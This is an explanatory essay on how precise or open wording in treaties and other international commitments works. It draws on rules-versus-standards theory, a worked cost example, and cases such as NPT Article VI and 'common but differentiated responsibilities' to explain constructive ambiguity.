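# Precision in international commitments: rules, standards and constructive ambiguity

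## What makes an international commitment precise or vague?

An international commitment is precise to the extent that its text narrows the range of reasonable readings of what it requires, permits or forbids. Some clauses fix a date, a number or a list of forbidden acts. Others call for "effective measures" or "high" standards without defining what would count. Precision affects whether governments can agree on a text and whether anyone can later show that one of them has broken it. The issue arises in peace settlements and arms control, and has recently come up in agreements on artificial intelligence.

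### Treaties, political commitments and resolutions

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state that has joined one must carry it out in good faith, even when its preferences change or its own laws conflict with the treaty. Lawyers call this principle *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept".

A political commitment can be worded much like a legal one, but it creates no legal duty. In May 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, provisionally defined such a text as a written agreement between states or international organizations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Fife (2026), the committee's chair, presented the definition in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act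 of 1975, an East–West accord on security in Europe. Its signatories stipulated that it was not eligible for registration with the UN, which is how states put a treaty on record.

The UN Security Council's fifteen members adopt resolutions by vote rather than by signing them. The UN Charter obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, though many resolutions contain only recommendations. The Council used its binding power after the 1991 Gulf War to impose weapons inspections and compensation payments on Iraq.

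### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes between the obligation, precision and delegation of international commitments. Obligation means that a commitment legally binds the states that accept it. Precision means that the rules "unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorize, or proscribe". Delegation means that states have authorized third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others, so a commitment can be binding but vague, or precise but not binding. The table lists some of the paper's examples, with each dimension simplified to high or low.

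| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Competition articles of the Treaty of Rome, 1957 | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
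| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The two ozone agreements are equally binding in law but differ in precision. The convention that states accepted in 1985 contains mostly general, even hortatory, commitments, which give governments little guidance on what to do. The protocol they added two years later sets detailed rules, although states still gave no outside body much authority over it.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization. If "legalized" already meant "obeyed", researchers could not investigate whether legal form changes what states do. They also do not consider more legalization inherently better.

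For Abbott and colleagues, a precise rule makes clear both the objective and the means of reaching it in a particular set of circumstances. Their scale runs from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation, through provisions with broad areas of discretion, to provisions under which nobody can determine whether conduct complies. They concede that comparing the precision of different wordings is difficult "except in a gross sense", and they fault an earlier four-point scale of "concreteness" because its author never described the points.

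### Where openness comes from

"Open term" is a convenient name for any wording that leaves its meaning to be settled later. Terms become open in several ways, and a remedy for one kind of openness does not always help with another.

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. Security Council Resolution 242, passed after the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, called for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Readers have taken this to mean all of those territories or only some of them, an ambiguity that adding the word "all" or "some" could have removed.

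Wording is vague when it has a single meaning but it is unclear exactly what that meaning covers. For example, a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement obliged its parties to "provide for high labor standards". Readers understand the word "high" but cannot tell how strict a standard must be to qualify, and adding a single word would not fix that.

A general term covers a wide class without naming its members. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force, for example, mentions no weapons. The Charter's provisions on force therefore apply whatever weapon a state uses, including nuclear weapons, according to the *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) from the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. States signed the Charter about three weeks before the first nuclear test, so its general wording covered a weapon that hardly any of the drafters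 knew about.

Drafters can also leave a matter out altogether. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as an agreement with certain characteristics, but it does not define "agreement". Fife reports that the 2026 drafting committee followed the same structure, so the term remains undefined.

Hedging words such as "endeavour" or "as appropriate" soften the demand itself. Under the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, members need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with "due regard" to their circumstances. The policies may be quite clear, but how hard a government has to try is left open. Abbott and colleagues class such clauses under weak obligation rather than low precision. The distinction is fair in principle but blurs in practice, since both create the same difficulty for anyone checking a state's conduct. Abbott and colleagues themselves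 cite a US State Department manual, according to which very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intention to avoid legal obligation.

### Rules and standards

Commitments also differ in when someone decides what they require. A community decides the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and the content of a standard case by case after someone has acted, as with a duty to drive safely. Legislatures typically write rules, while courts usually fill in standards. A standard lets a judge weigh the circumstances of each case, but it gives people less advance notice of what is required.

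Real clauses mix precise rules with vague standards. In the competition article of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, the drafters named the offences they could foresee, including agreements between firms to "fix purchase or selling prices". They could not foresee every abuse, so they also banned agreements whose object or effect was the "distortion of competition", and left the European Court to decide which agreements those were.

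A clause can become more or less precise while its wording stays the same. As the European Court decided cases and the Community's other institutions issued regulations, the treaty's loose competition standard acquired a detailed body of law, and a firm's lawyers could predict far more than they could have from the treaty text alone. A rule can also become less precise if it gathers enough exceptions that call for judgement. It therefore makes more sense to treat rule and standard as the ends of a scale than as two separate categories.

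### Precision and strictness

A commitment can be precise without being demanding. Abbott and colleagues give an example, which they credit to the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Suppose that drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below normal. An instruction to "drive slowly" brings them down to 40. A speed limit of 55 is far more precise but changes nothing, because everyone already complies with it. Drafters can also use precision to create exceptions and loopholes.

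A rule to drive "slowly" is strict only if drivers read the word against their own convenience. Abbott and colleagues expect little of this from states. They argue that where no third party has clear authority over a text, general wording is likely to let the subjects of most rules interpret it in their own interest. Precision and strictness are therefore separate properties, but a vague commitment is strict only if its readers cooperate.

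### Two clauses compared

Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) is a very precise commitment. It provides that a diplomatic mission's archives and documents "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be", so a host government cannot excuse interference by pleading that the papers were in a car or that the embassy had closed. Denza explains in *Inviolability of the Archives* that the drafters chose "inviolable" to convey that the host state must not interfere with the papers and must also protect them from unauthorized interference by others.

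Some interpretation remains even here. In 1961 an archive meant paper, but CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats the protection as covering electronic correspondence too. Still, the core meaning is clear enough that the British Parliament could copy the sentence unaltered into the *Diplomatic Privileges Act 1964*. The negotiators also had a settled subject. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a history of the treaty, attributes its success first to the central rules of diplomacy having been stable for over 200 years.

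Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and towards nuclear disarmament, and also to negotiate on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. Nearly every phrase leaves something open. "Effective" and "early" are vague, and "measures" is general. "Pursue" is a hedge, because a state can pursue negotiations for decades without concluding any. The article does not specify how many weapons should be eliminated, or whose should go first. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, contrasts such qualifications with wording like "shall conclude agreements by" a date.

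The NPT's drafters used precise wording elsewhere in the treaty, as the UN disarmament office's copy of the text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, shows. States without nuclear weapons "shall conclude" inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. For the original parties, negotiations had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state just as exactly, as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so India, which first exploded one in 1974, can never qualify.

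The difference was deliberate. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) describes how India and Sweden, among others, tried to tie the treaty to specific steps such as a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union answered that insisting on such steps would make a treaty impossible to negotiate. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced the wording that became Article VI, called it an "imperfect obligation".

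### When states read their own promises

Within a state, open wording is usually manageable. American antitrust law rests on the loose phrase "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and it works because courts and agencies have authority to apply the phrase and their decisions build up precedent. Between states, such institutions are less developed, and governments use them less. Abbott and colleagues observe that in most areas, the states that an imprecise norm is meant to govern interpret and apply it themselves (self-interpretation), and no central legislature can overturn a self-serving reading.

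How much vague wording matters depends on who besides the state itself can judge whether it applies. The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to interfere with certain rights in a loosely defined "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but the European Court of Human Rights supervises how they use this power. The NPT's withdrawal clause is equally loose, and no comparable body supervises a party's decision to leave "if it decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

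When a court has authority, vague wording expands the court's power rather than the state's. At the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it wanted to avoid a broad delegation of authority.

Under Article VI, the parties mostly judge their own compliance, and interpretations of the article differ widely. At a Carnegie Endowment (2011) debate, the legal scholar Daniel Joyner argued that the nuclear-weapon states were in breach because the arms control talks held so far were not disarmament negotiations. Christopher Ford, a lawyer and former American official, replied that the article calls only for negotiations in good faith and requires no specific steps. In the Arms Control Association's *The Role of Negotiation in International Arms Control Law*, the American government says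 it is committed to the obligation and cites as proof decades of agreements that helped cut its stockpile by 85 percent from the Cold War peak.

Governments spy on diplomatic files despite Article 24. CCDCOE notes that the victims regularly condemn this spying and that the offenders offer no legal justification for it. By contrast, a nuclear-weapon state accused under Article VI can find a justification in the article's wording.

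In an advisory opinion to the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice (1996) read Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as "an obligation to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament, and held that states must conclude negotiations as well as pursue them. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and the Court named no measures or date. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, it made the objective more precise but left the means as open as before.

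A binding ruling has proved harder to get. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went further, because only those states recognised the Court's jurisdiction on the matter, according to the ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017). Recognition is voluntary, and most states withhold it. *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) puts the number that accept it at 75, out of 193 UN members.

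Even in the British case, the court never ruled on what Article VI means. The judges split eight to eight on whether a legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, and the president cast the deciding vote for Britain. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) explains that earlier Marshallese statements had been too general to make Britain aware of an accusation against it in particular.

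The parties could instead agree on an interpretation at their review conferences, held roughly every five years. In May 2026, for the third conference in a row, they failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions as the main obstacle. These conferences work by consensus, so a dispute over one paragraph can prevent agreement on all the others, including those on disarmament.

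## When does a precise rule serve better than an open standard?

The states that drafted Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided a difficult negotiation by leaving its terms open, and the treaty's parties have disagreed about those terms ever since. Legal economists argue that precise wording takes more effort to write than open wording but less to apply. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) analyzes this trade-off for domestic law. The analysis needs some adjustment for treaties, because states write the norms that bind them and often have no court to apply those norms.

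### What rules and standards cost

Kaplow separates rules from standards only by when their content is decided. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a shorter restatement of his argument, uses the example of water pollution. A legislature can write a rule that lists the substances nobody may release into the water supply, or a standard that bans the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves the courts to decide afterwards which ones count. The distinction depends on how much people know in advance, whatever the wording. If everyone knows that the courts are likely to follow a recent government study of the dangers, the general ban works almost like a list.

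The list takes more work to write because someone has to study the substances and settle on safe thresholds before the law takes effect, whereas drafters of a general ban can put this work off. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) calls the public costs of rules "front loaded" and those of standards "back loaded".

Once the list exists, it saves effort every time somebody uses it. A factory manager or a judge can look up a substance to see whether the factory may discharge it. Under the general ban, the manager has to investigate the danger and predict how a court would judge it, and if a dispute follows, the court has to investigate again. Korobkin adds that rules should keep more disputes out of court, since two sides who expect the same verdict have little reason to pay for a trial.

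People also make fewer mistakes when they know what the law requires. Under a vague ban, some firms give up harmless activities for fear of punishment, while others go ahead with harmful ones because they underestimate that risk. A court might eventually draw finer distinctions than any list of banned activities, but Kaplow points out that those distinctions affect behaviour only if firms can predict them.

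Whether a precise rule is worth the effort of drafting depends on how often the situation it covers arises. The legislature drafts the rule once, but the rule saves effort every time someone uses it. Kaplow would therefore have the law specify in advance how to dispose of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, because many small businesses handle them and few could work out the effects of disposal on their own. For a rarely used substance, most of the situations a rule would cover may never arise, and the drafting effort would be wasted.

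The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to this frequency. Many people may obey a clear rule easily without ever going to court. Negligence suits are common, but some arise from circumstances so unusual that nobody could sensibly have written a rule for them.

A standard can be easier to follow than a precise rule. If the law requires only what is normal in the trade, a manufacturer disposing of a by-product can look at what competitors do, which Korobkin thinks is probably cheaper than learning a complex rule. A standard that allows disposal "where reasonable" is harder to follow, because the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives.

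### A formula and a worked example

These costs combine into a simple condition. A rule is cheaper overall when

**D < n × s**

where D is the extra cost of drafting the rule rather than the standard, n is the number of cases in which someone has to apply the norm, and s is the rule's saving per case. To find s, add the application cost and the error loss of an average case under the standard, then subtract the same sum for the rule. If s is zero or negative, no number of cases can justify the rule.

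The figures below are invented, not Kaplow's. Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and a standard costs 10, so the extra drafting cost, D, is 90. Each case costs 5 under the rule and 10 under the standard, so the saving per case, s, is 5. After 18 cases each has cost 190 in total, and from the nineteenth case the rule is cheaper.

Now suppose that the parties tend to read the standard in their own favour, and that this causes an average loss of 6 per case. A case under the standard then costs 16, s rises to 11, and the rule is already cheaper at the ninth case, with a total cost of 145 compared with 154 for the standard.

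Technical change can weaken the case for a rule. If new products make the rule fit badly, its cost per case might rise from 5 to 13. Without self-serving readings, the standard costs only 10 per case, so the rule never becomes cheaper overall. With them, the rule still becomes cheaper, but only after more than 30 cases.

| Assumptions | Rule, cost per case | Standard, cost per case | When the rule is cheaper |
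|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 10 | From case 19 |
| Self-serving readings | 5 | 16 | From case 9 |
| Technical change | 13 | 10 | Never |
| Both | 13 | 16 | From case 31 |

Technical change is so damaging in this example because nobody updates the rule. If the drafters could revise it for 40 and bring the cost per case back down to 5, the savings would cover the cost of revision after five cases. Kaplow notes that legislators and agencies often revise detailed tax and environmental rules, and that a rule gives useful guidance even if it will later change. The content of a standard can also shift over time, which makes it harder to predict.

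Korobkin gives more weight than Kaplow to the cost of revision. As safety devices become cheaper, a rule that excuses manufacturers for leaving one out may be right one year and wrong the next, whereas a duty to install "cost-justified" precautions would still be right. Treaties fit Korobkin's account better than Kaplow's. An amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, so revising a treaty can be nearly as hard as negotiating it. Numerical thresholds for AI models have the same problem.

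### Over- and under-inclusiveness

A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, and under-inclusive when it allows conduct that its purpose gives reason to forbid. A 65-mile-per-hour speed limit forbids a driver from going faster to get a sick friend to hospital, and taken alone it allows driving at 65 in thick fog.

With an under-inclusive rule, people also know exactly how far they can go. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted capital ships, defined as warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. The leading navies responded by building cruisers up to both limits. Kaplow acknowledges a similar problem in tax law, where writing more detailed rules in advance can make evasion easier.

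It seems to follow that standards are more accurate, because a judge can consider everything relevant. Kaplow rejects this as a comparison between a crude rule and an impossibly thorough judge. Real courts have limited time, and the parties to an ordinary negligence suit do not commission numerous expert studies. Tax codes draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if someone simply asked it what a person ought to pay. In Kaplow's view, then, lawmakers choose how much detail a norm should have separately from when to settle that detail, and the remedy for an over-inclusive rule may be a more detailed rule. (Kaplow calls this detail "precision", though a short rule with no exceptions can be very precise in the sense that Abbott and colleagues give the word.)

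Adding detail to a rule burdens people less than one might expect, because those who don't need the detail can ignore it. Kaplow imagines complex rules on the routes drivers may use to transport hazardous substances. Most drivers never carry such cargo and will not read the rules. The drivers whose behaviour matters are those who carry it regularly, and they will learn the rules.

That reasoning applies only partly to treaties. Once a treaty is in force, a government with no chemical industry can ignore most of a technical annex on chemicals. During the negotiations, however, each additional exception needs the agreement of governments that gain nothing from it, and they may want something in return.

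### When a large party can influence the standard

Kaplow's model assumes that whoever sets the requirement can find out, at some expense, what compliance would cost. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider the case where only the regulated parties know. Their main example is bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. More capital makes the banking system safer, but each bank bears the cost of its own capital and so holds too little. The cost is low enough to be worth the public benefit for only some banks.

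A regulator who writes a rule has to guess whether a bank is more likely to face a low cost, L, or a high cost, H, of meeting a high capital requirement. The public benefit, b, lies between the two costs. With a single bank, requiring high capital is worthwhile if the probability that its cost is low exceeds (H − b)/(H − L). If the costs were 2 and 10 and the benefit 5, the regulator would need to be more than 62.5 percent sure that the bank's cost is low.

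Under a standard, the regulator tells banks to take "due care", watches how much capital they choose to hold, and then decides how much is enough. If there are many small banks, the regulator can learn about costs across the industry from their choices, and no single bank can sway the outcome. A single large bank, however, has a reason to hold little capital at the start, even if holding more would cost it little. If raising capital later is expensive, the regulator will not insist on it, because the correction would cost more than it is worth. Kotowski and colleagues find that in this case the regulator does better to commit to a rule in advance. Standards become more attractive when the regulator knows little about compliance costs and late adjustment is cheap.

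The paper is about domestic regulators, but many treaties resemble its case of the single large bank. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and some arms control treaties have only two parties. If a state builds a weapon while the meaning of a limit is still unsettled, it becomes harder for the others to insist on a strict reading afterwards, because compliance would now mean dismantling the weapon. This is a reason to fix limits on military hardware before anyone builds it. But at that stage, negotiators may know too little about the technology to choose a sensible limit.

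### Applying the comparison to treaties

Under Kaplow's frequency test, a precise rule is better when the norm will be applied often. Treaties can pass this test even though they have fewer than two hundred parties and their disputes rarely reach a court, because the test counts every occasion for applying the norm, and these can be numerous even with two parties. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. For as long as the treaty operated normally, the two governments used the warhead limit in planning their deployments and checking each other's declarations.

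Situations that arise often favour a rule only if they resemble one another. *Rules vs. Standards in International Environmental Law* (Bodansky 2004) draws on Korobkin to suggest why the basic norms of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, are broad standards such as proportionality and necessity. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Whether it is excessive depends on the target, the weapon, the time of day and much else, so drafters could not list the forbidden attacks.

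International humanitarian law contains exact rules for situations that recur in much the same form. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, a prisoner of war who is questioned has to give only name, rank, date of birth and serial number, or equivalent information. Armies question prisoners in every war, and the prisoner's position varies little.

High stakes raise the cost of errors under both rules and standards, so they do not settle the choice between them. In the worked example, if misreading the standard once cost 100, the rule would cost less even if it applied only once, at 105 against 120 for the standard. But if a rule required the wrong response in one grave crisis, that error could cost far more than the rule had ever saved. Governments therefore have reason to spend more on drafting when the stakes are high, but whether they should spend it on a rule depends on how well they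 can foresee the cases.

Treaties differ from domestic law mainly in that states both write them and are bound by them. Kaplow compares costs for society as a whole, whereas a government may consider mainly its own costs. Bodansky observes that states presumably prefer effective norms when they care most about other states' compliance, and less effective norms when they care most about their own freedom of action.

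The self-serving readings in the worked example show how the two calculations can differ. The loss of 6 per case might consist of 10 lost by the other parties and 4 gained by the state that reads the standard generously. A state that expects to do nearly all of the generous reading may prefer the standard even if the rule is better for the group and a deal is possible without loose wording. Its generous readings may be in good faith. Korobkin lists self-serving bias among the errors of judgement that may affect rules and standards differently.

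Reciprocity is the strongest argument for precise rules between states. A government that will restrain itself only as long as others do needs to know what the others have agreed to do and whether they have done it. The 1985 ozone convention was worded so generally that a government could do very little and still claim to have done its share. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialized countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals at 1986 levels and to halve it by the end of the century. A government could compare other countries' figures with that schedule before making its next cut.

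This argument is weaker for human rights treaties. Governments do not usually make decent treatment of their own citizens conditional on what other governments do, and they cannot usefully retaliate against torture abroad by mistreating people at home.

### Incomplete contracts and the value of a court

Kaplow notes that the analysis of legal detail also bears on private contracts, whose drafters must decide how many contingencies to spell out. Economists have studied trade agreements in the same way. Horn, Maggi and Staiger (2010), in *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts*, assume that each policy regulated and each contingency provided for adds to the cost of writing an agreement. Governments can reduce this cost through rigidity, by making an obligation the same in all circumstances, or through discretion, by leaving a policy out of the agreement for each government to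 decide alone.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 agreement that underlies the world trading system, combines precise rules with open standards. Governments promise not to raise tariffs on listed goods above stated ceilings, but they keep wide freedom over domestic taxes, subsidies and product standards, subject to general principles such as non-discrimination. Both approaches have drawbacks. A fixed ceiling may be far too low when imports surge and an industry collapses, which is one reason the agreement also has escape clauses. And a government that cannot raise a tariff can use its freedom over domestic policy to protect the same producers with a subsidy.

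The formula for rules and standards does not account for gaps in the rest of the agreement. A tariff ceiling is about as precise as a commitment can be, but the agreement around it may still be incomplete, because the ceiling does not adjust to changed circumstances or restrain the policies that could replace a tariff. Making one clause more precise can simply move the dispute to whatever the text leaves open.

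*The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Staiger 2011) adds a court to this kind of model. The court can interpret vague terms, fill gaps or release a government from a rigid obligation that no longer makes sense, but it observes the facts imperfectly. How much authority the parties should give it depends on how accurate its rulings are likely to be, and the prospect of those rulings affects how much the agreement should specify. In the worked example, a court that prevented self-serving readings at no extra cost would eliminate the loss of 6 per case, and the rule would again need nineteen cases, rather than nine, to outperform the standard. A court that often got the facts wrong would replace that loss with losses from mistaken rulings.

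Negotiators seem to combine open wording with outside adjudication. Koremenos (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, reports a statistically significant pattern across economic, environmental, human rights and security agreements, in which less precise agreements are more likely to delegate dispute settlement to an international body. The pattern fits the theory but does not show whether governments add a court because the text is vague or accept a vague text because they already trust the court.

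### Drift between rules and standards

Some critics doubt that the distinction is firm enough to support such calculations, because exceptions can loosen a rule and court decisions can tighten a standard. Korobkin accepts that norms drift but thinks most are still recognizably rules or standards.

A standard can remain a standard even when courts apply it consistently. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. If several courts each weigh the matter afresh and decide that an apartment without heating does not qualify, the law is still a standard. It becomes partly a rule once a court treats an earlier decision as having settled the point for every unheated apartment.

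Such drift can reverse the result of the worked example. If precedents brought the standard's cost per case down from 10 to 5 after ten cases, its total cost would be 40 lower than the rule's from then on, provided the precedents cost nothing extra to produce. Kaplow questions whether waiting for a precedent makes sense, since people lack guidance in the meantime and a single lawsuit reveals only one set of facts. A study at the outset would often be a better way to learn.

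Disputes between states may never produce a precedent. Without one, Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has hardened little into a rule in the way Korobkin describes.

Kennedy (1976) makes a more far-reaching criticism in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, drawing mainly on contract law. He argues that disputes about the form and the substance of law are aspects of a single conflict, in which a preference for rigid rules tends to go with individualism and a preference for standards with altruism. If that is right, a choice between a rule and a standard cannot rest on costs alone, because people with different values disagree about what counts as a cost.

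Kaplow's comparison still holds despite the point about drift, because Kaplow already treats rules and standards as matters of degree and considers only how much people can know in advance. Kennedy's objection is harder to answer for treaties, because governments seldom agree on which outcomes are errors. If an over-inclusive missile limit bans a type that its owner considers purely defensive, the owner sees the ban as a loss, while a neighbour within range may see it as a gain.

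## Why do negotiators leave terms open on purpose?

Governments that disagree about an outcome can still accept the same text if it leaves that outcome undecided. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards assumes a single lawmaker looking for the most efficient way to guide behaviour. Negotiators must also find wording that the other governments will accept.

### The origin of "constructive ambiguity"

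Diplomats call the deliberate use of such wording "constructive ambiguity". Writers usually credit the phrase to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, though they sometimes say only that it is "attributed to" him. *Unconstructive Ambiguity in the Durban Climate Deal of COP 17 / CMP 7*, an article on the 2011 UN climate talks, also treats constructive ambiguity as Kissinger's approach. Kissinger reportedly used the phrase often in the talks after the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, but that does not show that he coined it. The practice is certainly older, since Resolution 242 dates from 1967 and Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968, before Kissinger joined the White House.

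The agreement that Egypt and Israel signed in November 1973 shows what he meant. Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army, and the Security Council had demanded that both sides return to their positions of 22 October. The agreement provided for talks on "the return to the October 22 positions" within a planned accord, under UN auspices, on separating the two forces. Egypt read this as requiring Israel to go back to those positions, while Israel read it as requiring only talks about separating the forces. In January 1974 the two sides agreed on a wider separation, and the October positions no longer mattered.

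### Consensus and postponement

When a conference decides by consensus rather than majority vote, any government that cares enough can block a clear sentence, so drafters look for words that nobody needs to oppose. The UN climate talks are an extreme case. Their members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they take nearly all decisions by consensus.

Biniaz (2016), in *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities*, draws on her work as a US State Department lawyer to catalogue the drafting devices that climate negotiators have used. Some devices split the difference between opposing views. Others, such as deliberate imprecision and postponement, sidestep the issue and let the parties keep their positions. Splitting the difference is easier with quantities, since a government that wants a 10 percent cut and one that wants 20 percent can meet at 15. They have no such midpoint if they disagree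 about whether a commitment should be legally binding.

When governments launched negotiations on a new climate agreement at Durban in 2011, they left open how far it would be legally binding. In the final hours they settled on wording that allowed an "agreed outcome with legal force". Biniaz (2016) explains in *Climate Change Negotiations* that this did not necessarily mean a fully binding instrument, although governments clearly intended something with more legal content than the non-binding Copenhagen Accord of 2009. They settled the question four years later with the Paris Agreement, a treaty that obliges each party to submit a climate plan but not to achieve the target in it. By then they knew what the agreement would contain, so they could decide which parts they were willing to make binding.

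Postponing a dispute helps only if something changes in the meantime. The parties may come to trust each other after cooperating on easier matters, or events may make the disputed point irrelevant, as happened with the October positions. But delay can also make a dispute harder to settle, because a party that controls the disputed territory or weapon can use the time to entrench its own interpretation.

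### Uncertainty and freedom of action

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made the general case in 2000 for softer commitments, meaning ones that are less precise, less binding or backed by weaker delegation. They accept that hard commitments have advantages, but argue that soft ones are easier to reach, infringe less on sovereignty, help states deal with uncertainty and help parties with different interests and power compromise.

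A government may not know whether a precise limit will help or hurt it, and loose wording reduces the risk of signing by letting it adapt later. Abbott and Snidal note that parties who dislike unknown odds may prefer an incomplete agreement even if a complete one would cost nothing to write. They add that states can instead write a precise agreement and provide for its renegotiation. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for flexibility, but not necessarily for vague wording. Similarly, a government that fears being bound can accept precise wording in a non-binding text, as the signatories of the Helsinki Final Act did.

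A government may also want to keep its freedom to act. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, explains why even states that want to cooperate might avoid making their promises as firm as possible. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other company, but a state that breaks a treaty usually suffers a loss of reputation that brings the other side little or no benefit. Firmer commitments therefore prevent some violations but increase the parties' combined loss from those that still occur. If both governments can imagine having to break the agreement one day, they may both prefer a weaker one.

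Guzman applies this reasoning to non-binding agreements and to the omission of monitoring and dispute settlement, but does not discuss wording. The reasoning extends fairly well to vague terms, since a violation that nobody can prove does less damage to a state's reputation. But vague terms may also leave a government that wants to comply unsure how to do so, whereas under an unmonitored treaty it can still know exactly what it has promised.

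Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, argues that vague wording can be a rational choice by governments that intend to cooperate. She classes the language of almost 40 percent of the human rights agreements in her sample as very or somewhat vague, compared with 2 percent of the economic ones. These percentages alone could also mean that governments use vague wording to escape their human rights promises. But she argues that the subject itself explains little of the difference, and that the kind of cooperation problem states face and the number of states taking part matter more. The number of participants ought to matter if governments use vague wording to reach consensus, because each additional government may object to a precise word.

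### Selling the agreement at home

A government often needs a legislature or the public to approve an agreement, and its opponents will search the text for concessions. Open wording gives each side something to quote in its defense. The United States and Australia recognized the value of pharmaceutical innovation in their 2004 free trade agreement, but they disagreed about how to measure it. The United States held that competitive markets should set the value, while Australia relied on expert assessment of how well a medicine works for its cost. Each government could tell its own drug companies and patients that it had defended its system.

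These claims can make a later dispute worse. Once ministers have told the public that a clause means one thing, accepting the other reading looks like a defeat, even if they would privately have compromised.

### "Common but differentiated responsibilities"

Governments negotiating the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 agreed that developed countries should act first, but the developed countries disagreed among themselves about why. Some thought they owed it because they had emitted so much greenhouse gas. Others said they should go first because they had the means, and denied responsibility for harm that nobody had recognized when the gas was emitted. The reason mattered because a duty based on past emissions resembles a debt and could support claims for compensation, while a duty based on means would extend to other countries as they grew richer.

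Under Article 3 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the parties should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under the next sentence, which begins with "Accordingly", developed countries should take the lead. That word can refer to their responsibilities, their capabilities or both. Biniaz, who negotiated the provision for the American government, said in 2002 that it was "purposely ambiguous" and that the drafters wrote it so that it could be argued either way. Her remarks are annexed to comments the United States (2024) submitted to the International Court of Justice.

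The negotiators could be more explicit where less was at stake. The non-binding Rio Declaration, adopted in the same year, refers both to the pressures that developed countries place on the environment and to the resources they command. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, attributes the difference to states being more cautious about a binding treaty.

An annex to the convention named the countries with heavier commitments, so the text was exact about who should go first and ambiguous only about why. One weakness of the list was that a country could join it only by consent. Mexico and South Korea stayed off it even after they joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries. Biniaz prefers the Montreal Protocol's approach, which gave developing countries ten extra years to comply only if their consumption of ozone-depleting substances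 per person was below a stated level. A country that exceeded the level lost the extra time automatically, and the drafters did not have to agree on a general principle of responsibility.

Governments later invoked the phrase in disputes its drafters had left unsettled. Biniaz describes a 2002 negotiation over funding for the UN Environment Programme, in which developing countries argued that the principle excused them from paying. The European Union replied that it did not apply to the budgets of international organizations. In her view, the phrase also made negotiators lazy, because they argued about whether the principle applied instead of how long a grace period should last.

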